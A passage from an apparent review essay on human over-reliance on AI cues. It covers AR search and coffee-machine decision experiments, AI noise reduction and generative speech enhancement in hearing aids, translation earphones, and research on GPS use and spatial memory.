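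People made errors on 3 percent of trials when the cue was right, 51 percent when it was wrong, and 25 percent when there was no cue. A wrong cue about doubled the error rate compared with no cue. But people given a wrong cue still found the target about half the time, well above the 13 percent accuracy with the wrong arrow in the earlier experiment.

Warden then compared the line, the arrow and the map, expecting incorrect cues to cause more errors when they were attached to the scene. The difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that placement makes no difference, because each person saw each type of cue give wrong information in only one trial. With 33 answers and an error rate near 50 percent, the estimate for a single cue is uncertain by about 17 percentage points in either direction.

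The experiment also tested for tunnelling. Participants sometimes had to look out for a rarer, more important object that the cue never marked. They missed it 65 percent of the time when they had a cue for the ordinary target, and almost as often when they didn't. Warden ran similar experiments on a desktop screen and in virtual reality. In all three experiments, people missed the important object slightly more often when they had a cue, but the difference was never statistically significant. Important objects appeared on few trials, so a real effect could have gone undetected. Still, the case for tunnelling depends mostly on the older military experiments.

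Wrong cues had the largest effect on errors in virtual reality, followed by the AR headset and then the desktop. Warden suggests that more realistic cues may seem more trustworthy. But the search was also hardest in virtual reality, where people had to find objects while moving along a path, and easiest on the desktop. As with Yeh's terrain, people may have followed the cue more because they had more trouble searching without it.

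### Choosing a coffee machine through the walls

Liu, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) compared AR directly with a map in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* They expected AR to help, reasoning that people using a map have to translate it into the space around them, which leaves less attention for judging the AI's advice.

In one experiment, 32 people wearing an Apple Vision Pro were taken to various points in a two-floor building and given 20 seconds to choose the quickest of four virtual coffee machines. In one condition, the headset showed a flat map with the machines and the number of people queuing at each. In the other, it showed the machines and queues of human figures at their locations in the building, as if the participant could see through the walls.

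The time to get a coffee was the walking distance at one metre per second, plus 15 seconds for each person in the queue. A machine 40 metres away with two people waiting would take 70 seconds, so one 60 metres away with no queue would be better, at 60 seconds. Every set of four machines contained one best choice (scored 1), two middling ones (0.5 each) and one worst (0). On half of the trials, a simulated AI suggested a machine. In every eight suggestions, it picked the best machine five times, a middling one twice and the worst once, for an average score of 0.75. Participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often.

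| Result | Map | View through walls |
|---|---|---|
| Median score without AI | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Median score with AI | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Poor suggestions accepted, per eight trials | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| Suggestions rejected for something worse, per eight trials | 0.84 | 1.63 |
| Median error rate when pointing to the chosen machine | 8% | 0% |

Over-reliance was about twice as common with the view through walls. The same view also made people better at pointing to the machine they had chosen, so it gave them a good sense of where things were. That sense could matter in an evacuation, where someone might pick the right exit from a map and then walk the wrong way.

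### More persuasive, or harder to check?

In Liu and colleagues' study, the scores without AI suggest that people with the view through walls were less able to recognise a bad suggestion because they had a poorer idea of which machine was best. Choosing at random would give an average score of 0.5. Without AI, people with the view through walls got only about a third of the way from there to a perfect score, while people with the map got three-quarters of the way. The result could instead mean that people find advice more convincing when it appears in the building around them.

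The task made this view especially hard to use. In each trial, all four machines were the same straight-line distance away, and only the walking distances differed. A machine just behind a wall could look close but require a long walk to reach. Some participants also had trouble counting the people in a queue because the figures overlapped. In the AI trials, participants missed the time limit 19 times with the view through walls and 8 times with the map.

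If AR only made the AI more persuasive, people would accept more of its good and poor suggestions alike. If it made the advice harder to check, they would be worse at telling the two apart. Each person received three poor suggestions in eight trials, so they accepted about 24 percent of them with the map and 47 percent with the AR view through walls. If nearly all the suggestions they wrongly rejected were for the best machine, they accepted about 83 percent of the best suggestions with the map and 67 percent with the AR view. The AR view made people accept more bad advice and less good advice, as we would expect if it made the advice harder to check.

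Some of the apparent over-reliance was probably also coincidence. A person who ignores the AI will sometimes choose the same poor machine that it suggests, and this happens more often to people who choose badly. If we treat the median scores as averages and assume that participants without AI never chose the worst machine, people who ignored the AI would match about 0.24 poor suggestions in eight trials with the map and 0.68 with the view through walls. Subtracting these matches reduces the gap in over-reliance from 0.69 trials to about 0.25. People surely did choose the worst machine sometimes, which would make the remaining gap somewhat larger.

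But the AI did influence people more in AR. With the view through walls, their scores were 0.20 higher than without AI when its suggestion was right and 0.16 lower when it was wrong. With the map, neither difference was statistically significant. In interviews, 22 of the 32 participants said that with the map they usually made their own choice before looking at the AI's, whereas with the view through walls they often started from the AI's suggestion. Starting from the suggestion would be sensible when one's own view is poor. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why a few people also said they trusted the suggestion more because it looked realistic and seemed physically present.

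Liu and colleagues attribute the over-reliance mainly to the difficulty of seeing and judging the information, not to blind trust. They also suggest that AR made people think less carefully. With AI, people took 11.2 seconds to decide in the view through walls and 12.1 seconds with the map, but the first figure excludes the time they spent finding the first two machines. The researchers subtracted nothing from the map time because they assumed that finding machines on the map took almost no time. Without the subtraction, people were slower in the view through walls.

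A better test of persuasion would give everyone the same readable distances and queue lengths and vary only whether the AI's choice was marked on the map or in the building. If people still accepted more poor suggestions in the building, difficulty couldn't be the reason. People using AR also seem to catch errors when they have the means to check. In *NavSight in the Wild* (2026), a study of a phone app that marks objects outdoors for people with low vision, every participant noticed recognition errors by comparing the marks with what they could see.

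### Are AR instructions more credible?

In *From Following to Understanding* (2025), a study of AR instructions for hands-on tasks, all 16 participants said they were generally sceptical of answers from chatbots such as ChatGPT, but none expressed similar doubts about the AR instructions. The researchers suggest that the instructions seemed to belong to the task because they appeared on top of it.

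This is suggestive, but it compares people's opinion of chatbots in general with their opinion of specific instructions they had just used. Someone may distrust chatbots on history or medicine but reasonably trust a step in a simple task. The paper also notes that the display was simple and didn't show where its information came from, which could have discouraged people from questioning the instructions on any kind of screen. To find out whether AR itself adds credibility, researchers would have to show the same instructions, with the same errors and source statement, in AR and on a tablet.

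AR content can also be wrong because someone has altered it on purpose. Security researchers study whether wearers notice such changes and how they respond. Deliberate errors are worse than accidental ones because an attacker can choose when they occur. If glasses mislabel one door in 100 at random, a wearer can usually trust them, but an attacker could make the one mislabeled door the exit during a fire. An attacker could also choose mistakes that are hard to see, much as Warden's group used lookalikes. Results from accidental errors may therefore underestimate how often people would follow deliberate ones.

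### When is it a mistake to follow the cue?

People who accept a wrong cue may still have weighed its reliability. In Warden and colleagues' experiment, the students whose cues were sometimes wrong got about 76 percent of all trials right with the arrow. The arrow was right 83 percent of the time, so they would have got 83 percent by always following it. In the coffee machine experiment, people with the view through walls had a median score of 0.70, while always following the AI would have scored 0.75. In both cases, people lost more by rejecting correct cues or following them incorrectly than they gained by catching wrong ones.

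Even someone who doubts a cue may be right to follow it. The odds that the arrow was right were 5 to 1. If a student felt that something was off about the object, and that feeling was three times as likely with a lookalike as with the real target, the odds would still be 5 to 3 that the arrow was right. Overriding the arrow would be justified only if the feeling were more than five times as likely with a lookalike.

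The best policy also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In 600 trials with one cue in six wrong, the results imply about 142 errors with the arrow, 87 of them when the cue is wrong, and about 157 with the picture, 57 of them when the cue is wrong. The arrow is better if every error is equally harmful. If an error caused by a wrong cue does more than one and a half times as much harm as any other, the picture is better, although people took about 15 seconds longer to use it. A warehouse worker fetching boxes would probably want the arrow, but a soldier deciding whether a vehicle is hostile should want something to compare it with.

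People's response times and confidence are better evidence that they failed to weigh the source. The students Warden and colleagues warned about errors were no slower overall than those told that the cue was always correct. They slowed down somewhat when the cue was wrong, so they weren't following it entirely blindly. But they still gave the wrong answer on 77 percent of those trials, in about the time they would have taken with a perfect cue. Liu's participants were equally confident in all conditions, although they scored much lower with the view through walls. They don't seem to have realised how much less they could see for themselves, and without knowing that, they couldn't judge how much to rely on the AI.

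Neither group knew the actual error rate, though, or got feedback that would have let them learn it. Warden and colleagues didn't ask the students how reliable they thought the cues were, so we don't know how well their trust matched the cues' reliability. A student who guessed that the arrow was right 98 percent of the time would have had little reason to check it, and the mistake would have been in the guess. The military personnel did respond to a less reliable cue, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. So people who know that a cue comes from a machine, and even that it can be wrong, often accept its mistakes when checking is slow or difficult. It remains unproven that an AR cue leads them to do so more often than an equally informative map.

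## Engineering tests and listening trials of AI hearing aids and earphones

Hearing-aid wearers often can't tell what the device has changed, whereas people following an AR arrow can see the arrow, so we would most expect hearing-aid wearers to lose track of the source. Most of the evidence is about how reliable the devices are, including how many words people understand with them and how often some kinds of software get words wrong. Researchers have hardly studied whether listeners notice these errors.

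### How a neural network turns down noise

Older noise reduction made listening more comfortable but didn't help people recognise more words, according to the review *Hearing Smarter*. Newer hearing aids use a neural network, which typically estimates a mask, a set of numbers that determine how much of each part of the sound the device keeps.

The device cuts the incoming sound into overlapping frames a few milliseconds long and splits each frame into frequency bands. A vowel mostly fills the lower bands and an "s" the higher ones. The network estimates how much of the sound in each band is speech, and the device multiplies the sound by that estimate:

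cleaned sound(*t*, *f*) = *M*(*t*, *f*) × noisy sound(*t*, *f*)

Here *t* is the frame, *f* is the band and *M* is the mask. Suppose a low band contains a vowel and a little noise, and a high band contains mostly the clatter of plates. The network might set the mask to 0.9 for the low band and 0.1 for the high one. The 0.1 makes the plates 20 decibels (dB) quieter. The device then adds the bands back together and joins the frames into continuous sound. To train the network, researchers add recorded noise to clean speech, so they know the correct output and can adjust the network until it comes close.

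All this has to happen quickly, or wearers hear an echo. *Real-time multichannel deep speech enhancement in hearing aids* (Westhausen, Kayser and colleagues, 2024) describes a research system that starts a new 4-millisecond frame every 2 milliseconds and delays the sound by about 14 milliseconds in total. *Perceptual effects of reducing algorithmic latency on deep-learning based noise reduction* (Healy, Yoho and colleagues, 2025) reports that people with mild to moderate hearing loss generally start to notice a delay, or find it disruptive, at 15 to 30 milliseconds.

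The best-documented device on sale is the Phonak Audéo Sphere, which came out in 2024. *Electromyographic responses of the auriculomotor system during effortful listening* describes how it uses a network of 4.5 million parameters to compute a mask for 64 frequency bands. The mask adjusts the timing of the sound waves as well as their loudness.

### Software that produces new speech

Generative speech enhancement uses the noisy recording as a guide for producing new speech. A recent example, *AuraSE* (Shen, Qian and colleagues, 2026), starts from random noise and changes it in ten small steps into a plausible pattern of clean speech. At each step, a network uses the noisy recording and a speech recogniser's transcript to work out the next change. Another network then turns the finished pattern into sound. Shen and colleagues warn that systems of this kind can change words, add speech sounds,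 drop quiet speech or alter the speaker's voice while still producing fluent, high-quality audio.

Masking and generative systems differ most when the input is ambiguous. Suppose a band is equally likely to contain speech of strength 1 or no speech. Researchers often train masking networks to minimise the average squared error, and such a network should output 0.5, because the average squared error is then 0.25, whereas an output of 0 or 1 would give 0.5. Doubtful speech therefore comes out faint or blurred, which gives the listener a hint that something is missing. A generative system instead outputs one of the two possibilities, either full-strength speech or none.

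Masking can also lead to wrong words. If the network removes the quiet "n" at the end of "fifteen", the listener may well hear "fifty". But a mask mostly turns down sound that reached the microphone, so it is much less likely to add a clear consonant that nobody said.

The Phonak aid uses a mask, and none of the listening trials described below tested a generative hearing aid, so the faults of generative systems are not evidence against hearing aids now on sale. Generative systems are hard to put in a hearing aid partly because of their size. One discussed below has 1.9 billion parameters, about 420 times as many as Phonak's network. Earphones that leave the processing to a phone could probably use generative systems sooner.

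### How much do wearers gain?

Many trials measure a speech reception threshold, which is how loud speech must be relative to the noise for a listener to get half the words right. At 0 dB, speech and noise are equally loud. A lower threshold is better.

Diehl, Singer and colleagues (2023), in *Restoring speech intelligibility for hearing aid users with deep learning*, tested a masking network with 16 people who wore their own hearing aids. In steady noise, the network improved their median threshold from −3.3 dB to about −6 dB, roughly the same as the −5.8 dB for people with normal hearing and no noise reduction. The median improvement was 3.5 dB in both steady noise and restaurant noise, and 2.8 dB in traffic noise.

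These gains came from a laptop that cleaned the sound before a loudspeaker played it. The delay was up to 370 milliseconds, which would be far too long for a conversation. Participants also heard each kind of noise first without the network and then with it, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Six of the ten authors worked for Audatic, the company behind the system, though the paper declares no competing interests.

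A follow-up, *Deep learning-based denoising streamed from mobile phones improves speech-in-noise understanding*, ran a smaller network on a phone and streamed the result to the hearing aids of 26 people. Their thresholds, this time for getting 70 percent of the words right, improved by about 1.2 dB. The paper's headline figure of 1.6 dB comes from taking each person's best result from three settings, which counts some lucky scores as benefit. The research team included employees of Audatic and of Sonova, Phonak's parent company.

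Healy and colleagues found larger gains with a network of about 55 million parameters. They are mostly at Ohio State University and declare no conflict of interest. Ten people with hearing loss listened over headphones to sentences mixed with the babble of 20 talkers. The network raised the share of words they got right by 47 percentage points when the speech was 2 dB quieter than the babble, by 31 points when the two were equally loud, and by 14 points when the speech was 3 dB louder. In the hardest condition, they got 87.5 percent right with the network, about the same as young people with normal hearing who listened without it. Healy and colleagues did not try to shrink the network to fit a device.

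The results for the Phonak aid are more modest. Folkeard, Ashkanichenarlogh and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deep Neural Network Implementation on Speech Recognition, Listening Effort*, fitted it to 20 experienced wearers with an average age of 76. The team again included Sonova employees. The best setting combined the network with directional microphones, which pick up more sound from one direction than from others. Averaged over all the conditions, wearers scored about 14 points higher with this setting than with no processing, and 8 points higher than with directional microphones and older noise reduction, on a scale close to percentage points.

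But the benefit depended heavily on the situation. When the speech came from in front and the noise was other people talking, the network made no significant difference, with or without the directional microphones. The microphones accounted for nearly all the improvement there, raising scores by about 25 percentage points. Westhausen and colleagues found that their best network beat ordinary directional microphones by 1.3 dB when two other voices came from the sides, but no network was significantly better in cafeteria noise. In *Brain benefits of deep learning-based noise management in experienced hearing aid users*, people found listening easier with a network programme than with the standard one, but the network programme also switched on directional microphones.

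So networks can help people understand more words, and wearers have good reason to use them. But these scores don't distinguish words that listeners missed from words that they confidently misheard. For example, one device might convey 88 of 100 words correctly, leave ten unclear and make two sound like other words. Another might convey 92 correctly and make the other eight sound like other words. The second device would score higher, but its user would believe four times as many wrong words. Healy and colleagues told people to guess when they were unsure, and Westhausen and colleagues had them choose each word from ten options on a touch screen. In both trials, a wrong guess counted the same as a confident mistake.

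### Wrong words under heavy noise

Engineers have measured how often enhancement software changes words. Rong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PASE*, mixed 1,000 recordings of English speech with noise that ranged from somewhat louder than the speech to much quieter. They ran the recordings through several enhancement systems, had a speech recogniser transcribe the results, and calculated the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the original. Another program estimated how natural each recording sounded, with higher scores for more natural speech.

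| Recording | Word error rate | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Clean original | 2.6% | 3.26 |
| Noisy, not processed | 14.4% | 1.44 |
| TF-GridNet (not generative) | 9.9% | 2.62 |
| PASE (generative) | 7.5% | 3.09 |
| Adobe Enhance Speech V2 (commercial) | 21.3% | 4.09 |
| FlowSE (generative) | 30.1% | 1.74 |
| LLaSE-G1 (generative) | 36.6% | 3.17 |
| StoRM (generative) | 45.9% | 2.55 |

Adobe's product for cleaning up recordings scored higher for naturalness than the clean originals, but the recogniser got about one word in five wrong on its output. The product also made the speakers sound less like themselves, and LLaSE-G1 changed their voices even more. Listeners who chose between these systems by how good they sounded would therefore choose badly.

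The difference between the two kinds of software is probably smaller than it looks in the table, though. Rong and colleagues trained TF-GridNet themselves, and trained PASE on mixtures made in the same way as the test recordings. They used the other research systems as released, so those systems may have done worse partly because the test recordings were unfamiliar. Some of the recogniser's errors could also come from odd sounds that a human listener would ignore, and a missing word counts the same as an invented one.

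PASE made fewer errors than TF-GridNet, so generative software isn't necessarily less accurate. Its developers built it on WavLM, a large network already trained to fill in hidden stretches of speech. When they trained the cleaning stage from scratch instead, the word error rate rose from about 8 to 39 percent. Learning which speech sounds are likely to follow one another evidently helps a system recover speech masked by noise, but it may also make the remaining mistakes more plausible.

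Plausible mistakes are likely to do more harm than ridiculous ones. *Are These Even Words?* (2025) describes generative systems that produce meaningless speech-like sounds when their input is badly degraded. A listener who hears these sounds will probably ask the speaker to repeat the sentence, but if the system changes "Thursday" to "Tuesday", the listener won't know to ask and will turn up on the wrong day.

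### Do listeners notice an invented word?

Researchers don't seem to have tested directly whether listeners lose track of the source when AI processes what they hear. The closest evidence comes from the 2025 URGENT challenge, a competition between speech enhancement systems. Sach, Fu and colleagues (*P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing*, 2025) had online listeners rate the systems' output in English, German, Chinese and Japanese, with eight ratings for each recording.

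They also measured how well each system preserved the speech sounds by counting how many sounds someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn the output back into the original. If "fifteen" has six sounds and the system drops the last one, the similarity is about 0.83. That is a high score for a mistake that turns 15 into 50, so the measure is good at detecting changes but doesn't reflect how much they matter.

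One generative system got the highest rating for English, 3.69 out of 5, though its speech sounds matched the originals less well than the top-ranked system's did (0.71 against 0.81). For Chinese, listeners rated its output much higher than the unprocessed noisy recordings (3.33 against 1.84), but it was no more similar to the original speech than those recordings were (0.56 against 0.59).

However, these listeners may not have been listening for wrong words. They were asked to rate the overall quality of the sample and had no original to compare it with. In *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge*, Saijo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that listeners in such a test could hardly penalise wrong words as long as the speech sounded natural, and call for a new kind of listening test that takes the words into account.

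Hearing-aid wearers don't have the original either, but they can follow the rest of the conversation, see the speaker's lips and guess what the speaker is likely to say, so they might catch mistakes that the online listeners couldn't. A better experiment would play people sentences in which the software had changed a known word, ask what they heard and how sure they were, and only then ask whether anything had sounded wrong.

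### Mandarin tones

The most relevant test of a hearing aid on sale concerns pitch. In Mandarin, the syllable "ma" means "mother" with a flat pitch and "hemp" with a rising one, so a network that distorted pitch while removing noise could change one word into another. Yuxia Wang and colleagues tested the Phonak aid for this in 2026. A Phonak researcher who worked on the study co-wrote the company's account of the results, *New research explores DNN denoising and Mandarin tone perception*.

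Nineteen people with hearing loss listened to syllables that ranged in nine steps from flat to rising pitch, and said which tone they heard. People who perceive the tones well switch abruptly from one answer to the other as the pitch changes. When cafeteria noise was as loud as the speech, 17 people showed this pattern with the network on, including all nine who showed it with the network off. When the noise was 5 dB louder than the speech, the network made no significant difference.

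This result favors the device, but the evidence is limited to two tones, and the main measure was how sharply people switched between them. Someone could switch sharply at the wrong pitch and still mistake one word for another. Still, if the network had badly distorted pitch, we would expect at least a few people to have done worse with it on, and none did.

### Warning sounds and direction

A network trained to keep speech and remove everything else will remove the sound of a car horn as noise. Diehl and colleagues, for example, took their training noise from large collections of sound effects. They suggest mixing about 10 percent of the original sound back in so that wearers don't feel cut off from their surroundings.

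The phone system let people choose the mixture of processed and original sound. At a setting of 80 percent, a horn that the network removed completely would still come through at a fifth of its original strength, or 14 dB quieter. At 100 percent, it would disappear from the streamed sound. In one of the tests, at least half of the participants chose 100 percent, though they were rating recordings at a computer and didn't need to listen for traffic.

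Devices on sale probably suppress sound less drastically. The manufacturer says Phonak's network makes speech stand out from noise by up to 10 dB, and a horn that is 10 dB quieter is still loud. Many wearers also have vented earpieces, which let in some outside sound directly. But none of the trials described here tested whether people could hear an alarm or a horn with the network on, so the results don't show how often they would miss one.

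Processing can also affect where sounds seem to come from. People locate a sound partly by comparing what reaches each ear. Westhausen and colleagues explain that one traditional method, which combines the microphones on both sides of the head, preserves these differences only for sound from straight ahead. Their best network produces a separate output for each ear but focuses on a narrow area in front. In a simulation, it made speech from 45 degrees to the side 30 dB quieter. With that reduction, someone speaking at a normal 65 dB would come through at 35 dB, which a wearer with hearing loss could easily miss and might therefore think that nobody had spoken.

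Networks don't always favour the front so strongly. In Folkeard and colleagues' trial, people listening to a voice from the side among other talkers did better with the network setting than with older noise reduction. The older setting combined the microphones of both ears, while the network setting used each ear's microphones separately, which could explain some of the difference.

### Earphones that translate

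Some earphones, including models from Apple and Google, can work with a phone to translate speech as someone talks. Typically, a recogniser turns the speech into text, another system translates the text, and a synthetic voice reads out the translation. The listener hears fluent sentences in a voice that isn't the speaker's.

Errors can enter at each stage. If the recogniser gets 95 percent of sentences right and the translator gets 95 percent of those right, about one sentence in ten will be wrong, and it will sound as fluent as the rest. The listener is unlikely to notice, because people who need a translation usually can't compare it with the original.

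Most users will know they are listening to a machine, since the voice is different and arrives late. They are more likely to forget the source afterwards. A woman who hears a landlord's terms through translation earphones may later tell her husband, "He said we could leave with a month's notice." Those words came from the translation, and the landlord may not have meant that. She would probably say the same after using a human interpreter, but she might then remember the interpreter as someone who could have made a mistake.

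Translation in a copy of the speaker's own voice should make source confusion worse, since people confuse similar sources more often than dissimilar ones. This prediction comes from memory research and needs to be tested with real earphones.

### Why wearers often can't check, and whether it matters

Someone who doubts a label on AI glasses can look at the face beside it. A hearing-aid wearer who doubts a word could switch off the network and ask the speaker to repeat it, but this works worst when the network is most useful. In the hardest condition of Healy and colleagues' test, people with hearing loss got 87.5 percent of the words right with the network and only about 40 percent without it. Without the network, they would usually learn only that they couldn't understand the word. Repeating the word back to the speaker is a better check, because the speaker knows what they said and doesn't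 depend on the listener's device, but wearers have to suspect a mistake before they do this.

Hearing loss also causes confident mishearing. People who can't hear every sound fill the gaps from context, usually without realising it, and they can't tell from the sound when they have guessed wrong. It would be unfair to blame a device for errors its wearer would have made without it.

The same figures support this reply. People got wrong or missed about 60 percent of the words without the network, and got 12.5 percent wrong with it. Even if they were confident about every remaining error, the network would still have reduced confident mishearing, as long as they had been confident about more than about a fifth of their errors without it. Nobody measured their confidence, so we don't know whether they were, but a network that helps this much probably does reduce confident mishearing.

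The results are much less favourable for generative systems in heavy noise, where several produced more errors than the noisy recordings they were meant to improve. These systems may also remove the warning that a muffled voice gives, so clarity may not be a reasonable guide to accuracy. It was still a reasonable guide with the hearing aid in Folkeard and colleagues' trial, where speech generally sounded clearer to wearers in the conditions where they understood more of it.

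## Long-term use and accidents: satellite navigation and AI-assisted colonoscopy

People have used satellite navigation for more than twenty years, much longer than they have worn AR glasses or AI hearing aids. Psychologists have had time to compare heavy and light users, and newspapers have reported what happens when drivers follow bad directions. Most of this evidence concerns how well people navigate without the device, or whether they followed its directions. Researchers have rarely asked people how they think they found their way.

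### What people learn from a guided route

In 2008, Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had three groups of people walk six routes. One group used a GPS device, another used maps, and the third walked each route unaided after an experimenter had led them along it once. Everyone then estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the shape of the route. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) reports that the GPS group did worse at both tasks than the group that had followed the experimenter. *GPS use and navigation ability*, a review of 23 studies by Miola, Muffato and colleagues, adds that GPS users stopped more often and walked further than the other groups, though they reached their goals just as reliably. GPS devices had small screens in 2008 and few people had much practice with them, which could explain the stops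 and detours.

Later experiments gave mixed results. In 2012, Münzer and colleagues found that people with turn-by-turn guidance made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or compass, but learned less about the layout of the area. According to *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024), spoken turn instructions in a simulated drive by Fenech and colleagues made people worse at recognising scenes from the route and slower when they tried to repeat it. But when Ishikawa compared GPS with paper maps again in 2019, the two groups were equally good at estimating directions. GPS users did better in two of the studies that Miola and colleagues reviewed. In one, they could keep using the device during the test. In the other, they drew more paths on their maps, but no more landmarks, than people who had asked others for directions.

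Researchers disagree about why guidance interferes with learning. Gardony and colleagues blame divided attention, because people keep switching between the device and the street. Dahmani and Bohbot think the main cause is that people stop engaging with their surroundings when they no longer make the decisions. They point out that the aid in Gardony's experiments showed only the distance and direction of the goal, so users still chose the route. A wearable that displays an arrow over the street or gives spoken directions should reduce the switching, but its users still wouldn't be making the decisions.

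Miola and colleagues pooled the results and found a correlation of −0.18 between GPS use and knowledge of the environment. This effect is small, with GPS use accounting for about 3 percent of the differences in that knowledge between people. The correlation between GPS use and wayfinding, which researchers mostly tested while people were using the device, was 0.07, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.28 and 0.41. About 70 percent of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.

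People can know little about a route and still remember that a device chose it. A tourist who can't draw the way from the station to her hotel may remember that she followed her phone's directions, and her inability to draw the route may even remind her that she did.

### Navigation aids in AR glasses

Kumaran, Bullock and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Navigation Aids on Search Performance and Object Recall*, tested three navigation aids in a HoloLens 2 headset. Twenty-four people searched a university concourse of about 1,450 square metres for 24 virtual gems, once with arrows above the gems, once with a radar display, once with a compass bar, and once with no aid. They also had to respond whenever they heard a particular word.

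All three aids made the search faster, and people liked the arrows best. With the radar or compass they looked at the display more and at their surroundings less, and with the compass they were slower to respond to the word. After the fourth search, they classified each object on a list as absent, real, virtual, or present in both forms. They were much less accurate about real objects than about virtual ones. The gap was 1.79 standard deviations, compared with 1.37 in an earlier experiment without navigation aids. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the aids drew attention away from the physical surroundings.

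The eye-tracking results support this explanation, but the recall test can't confirm it. Everyone had used all three aids before the test, so the researchers couldn't compare recall after arrows with recall after no aid. The test also shares two weaknesses with the earlier experiment: all the targets were virtual, and the scoring didn't separate source confusion from plain forgetting.

Only one of the studies in Miola and colleagues' review followed people who used AR glasses for months. In *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*, Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018) gave 17 people glasses with GPS guidance, which they used for navigation about three hours a week for three months, and compared them with 16 others. Miola and colleagues report that the glasses had no significant effect on how well people found their way or estimated directions.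 With 17 users, the study could have missed a modest effect, and someone who wears glasses all day would get far more guidance than these users did.

### Fifty drivers in a virtual maze

Dahmani and Bohbot studied whether people who use GPS for years become worse at navigating without it. They recruited 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week, and interviewed them to estimate how many hours each had spent using GPS. The participants then explored two virtual mazes that distinguish between two ways of finding a place. One is to learn where it lies among the landmarks, which depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that also supports memory for events. The other, which following a GPS resembles, is to learn a response, such as turning left at the church. It depends on the caudate nucleus, which also handles habits.

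In the first maze, 12 paths lead out from a central platform, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the distance. Participants see the paths in six neighbouring pairs and learn which path in each pair leads to an object. Suppose paths 3 and 4 appear together, with path 3 on the left, and path 3 has the object. One person remembers that the object is slightly to the right of the pyramids, and another remembers to go left on seeing them. Both find it every time. Then the software pairs path 3 with path 2, which puts path 3 on the right. The first person still finds the object, while the second goes left and finds nothing. Each participant did two test trials of this kind, with four choices in each.

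In the second maze, barriers blocked four of the eight paths, and participants collected objects from the other four. The barriers then disappeared, and participants had to collect the remaining objects without going back down the first four paths. Afterwards they drew a map of the maze and explained how they had remembered the paths.

People with more lifetime hours of GPS use did somewhat worse on the first test trial (a correlation of −0.22), drew poorer maps (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26), but they learned both mazes as quickly as the others. These correlations are weak, each accounting for 5 to 7 percent of the differences between people. Dahmani and Bohbot used one-sided tests because they had predicted that GPS users would do worse. With 50 people, a correlation has to be about 0.28 to be significant in a two-sided test, and none of the correlations with lifetime hours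 was that strong.

About three years later, they invited everyone back, but only 13 returned, as many participants had been students and had since moved away or become unreachable. Among these 13, people who had used GPS for more hours in the meantime declined more on the second test trial of the first maze (−0.68) and in their map drawing (−0.52).

Dahmani and Bohbot infer that GPS use probably caused the decline. Lifetime hours of GPS use had almost no correlation with self-rated sense of direction (0.07), and people who used GPS more over the three years did not report that their sense of direction had got worse. Dahmani and Bohbot reason that if failing spatial memory had led people to use GPS, the heavy users should have rated their sense of direction as poor.

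This argument assumes that people know how well they navigate, which the same experiment gives reason to doubt. Self-rated sense of direction was unrelated to performance in the second maze. In the first, people who thought they had a good sense of direction learned faster but made more mistakes on the second test trial. Someone could therefore be a poor navigator, rely on GPS for that reason, and still rate their sense of direction as average. The evidence about change over time is even weaker. The correlation between hours of GPS use and change in self-rating was 0.29, but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.92 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive.

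The results from the 13 people who returned are inconclusive for other reasons too. These people chose whether to come back and how much to use GPS, so anything that affected both their GPS use and their performance could have produced the correlation. For example, a person with a tiring new job across town might drive with GPS every day and also try less hard in a maze. The second test trial has a maximum score of four, so one or two wrong turns by a few people could change the result a great deal. There was no relationship on the first trial (0.05), and only a weak one (−0.15) on the two trials combined, which Dahmani and Bohbot treat as the measure of landmark learning. The correlations would also look the same if light users had improved on their second visit to the mazes while heavy users had stayed level. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against drawing strong conclusions from so few people.

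### Do poor navigators choose more guidance?

People who find it hard to learn their way around have good reason to use GPS more, which alone could explain why heavy users do worse on tests. Topete and colleagues consider both this explanation and the possibility that GPS causes the weakness. They note that the two could reinforce each other if people who lack confidence rely on GPS and then get less practice.

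In one survey, 249 students answered questions about four uses of GPS: turn-by-turn directions, planning a route in advance, checking time and traffic, and finding services such as petrol stations. They most often used it to check time and traffic, which people can't do from memory, however well they know the streets. Students used GPS less in places they knew well, even if they rated their sense of direction as poor. Those who felt more dependent on GPS tended to rate their sense of direction much lower (−0.56).

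Sixty-one of the students also learned the positions of eight buildings on a virtual campus. Those who felt more dependent on GPS did worse (correlation −0.34). The correlation with actual use of turn-by-turn directions was smaller and not statistically significant (−0.23), and for route planning it was practically zero. If following instructions damaged people's ability, we might expect turn-by-turn use to predict poor performance better than feeling dependent does. Feeling dependent was the better predictor, which slightly favours the explanation that weak navigators know they need help, although with 61 people the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance.

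In *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2022) tested 108 Chinese students on a task closer to reading a map. The students saw a three-dimensional street map with one building marked in red for 15 seconds, then had 30 seconds to find that building on a rotated flat map. Students who were more dependent on GPS were just as accurate and just as fast, but they looked at more separate points on the city maps before answering. This difference also appeared among students who played video games for less than two hours a day. Yan and colleagues interpret the extra looking as a sign of impaired spatial cognition, which is a strong claim given that accuracy and speed were the same. The task also tests memory over seconds, so it can't rule out an effect on learning a town over months.

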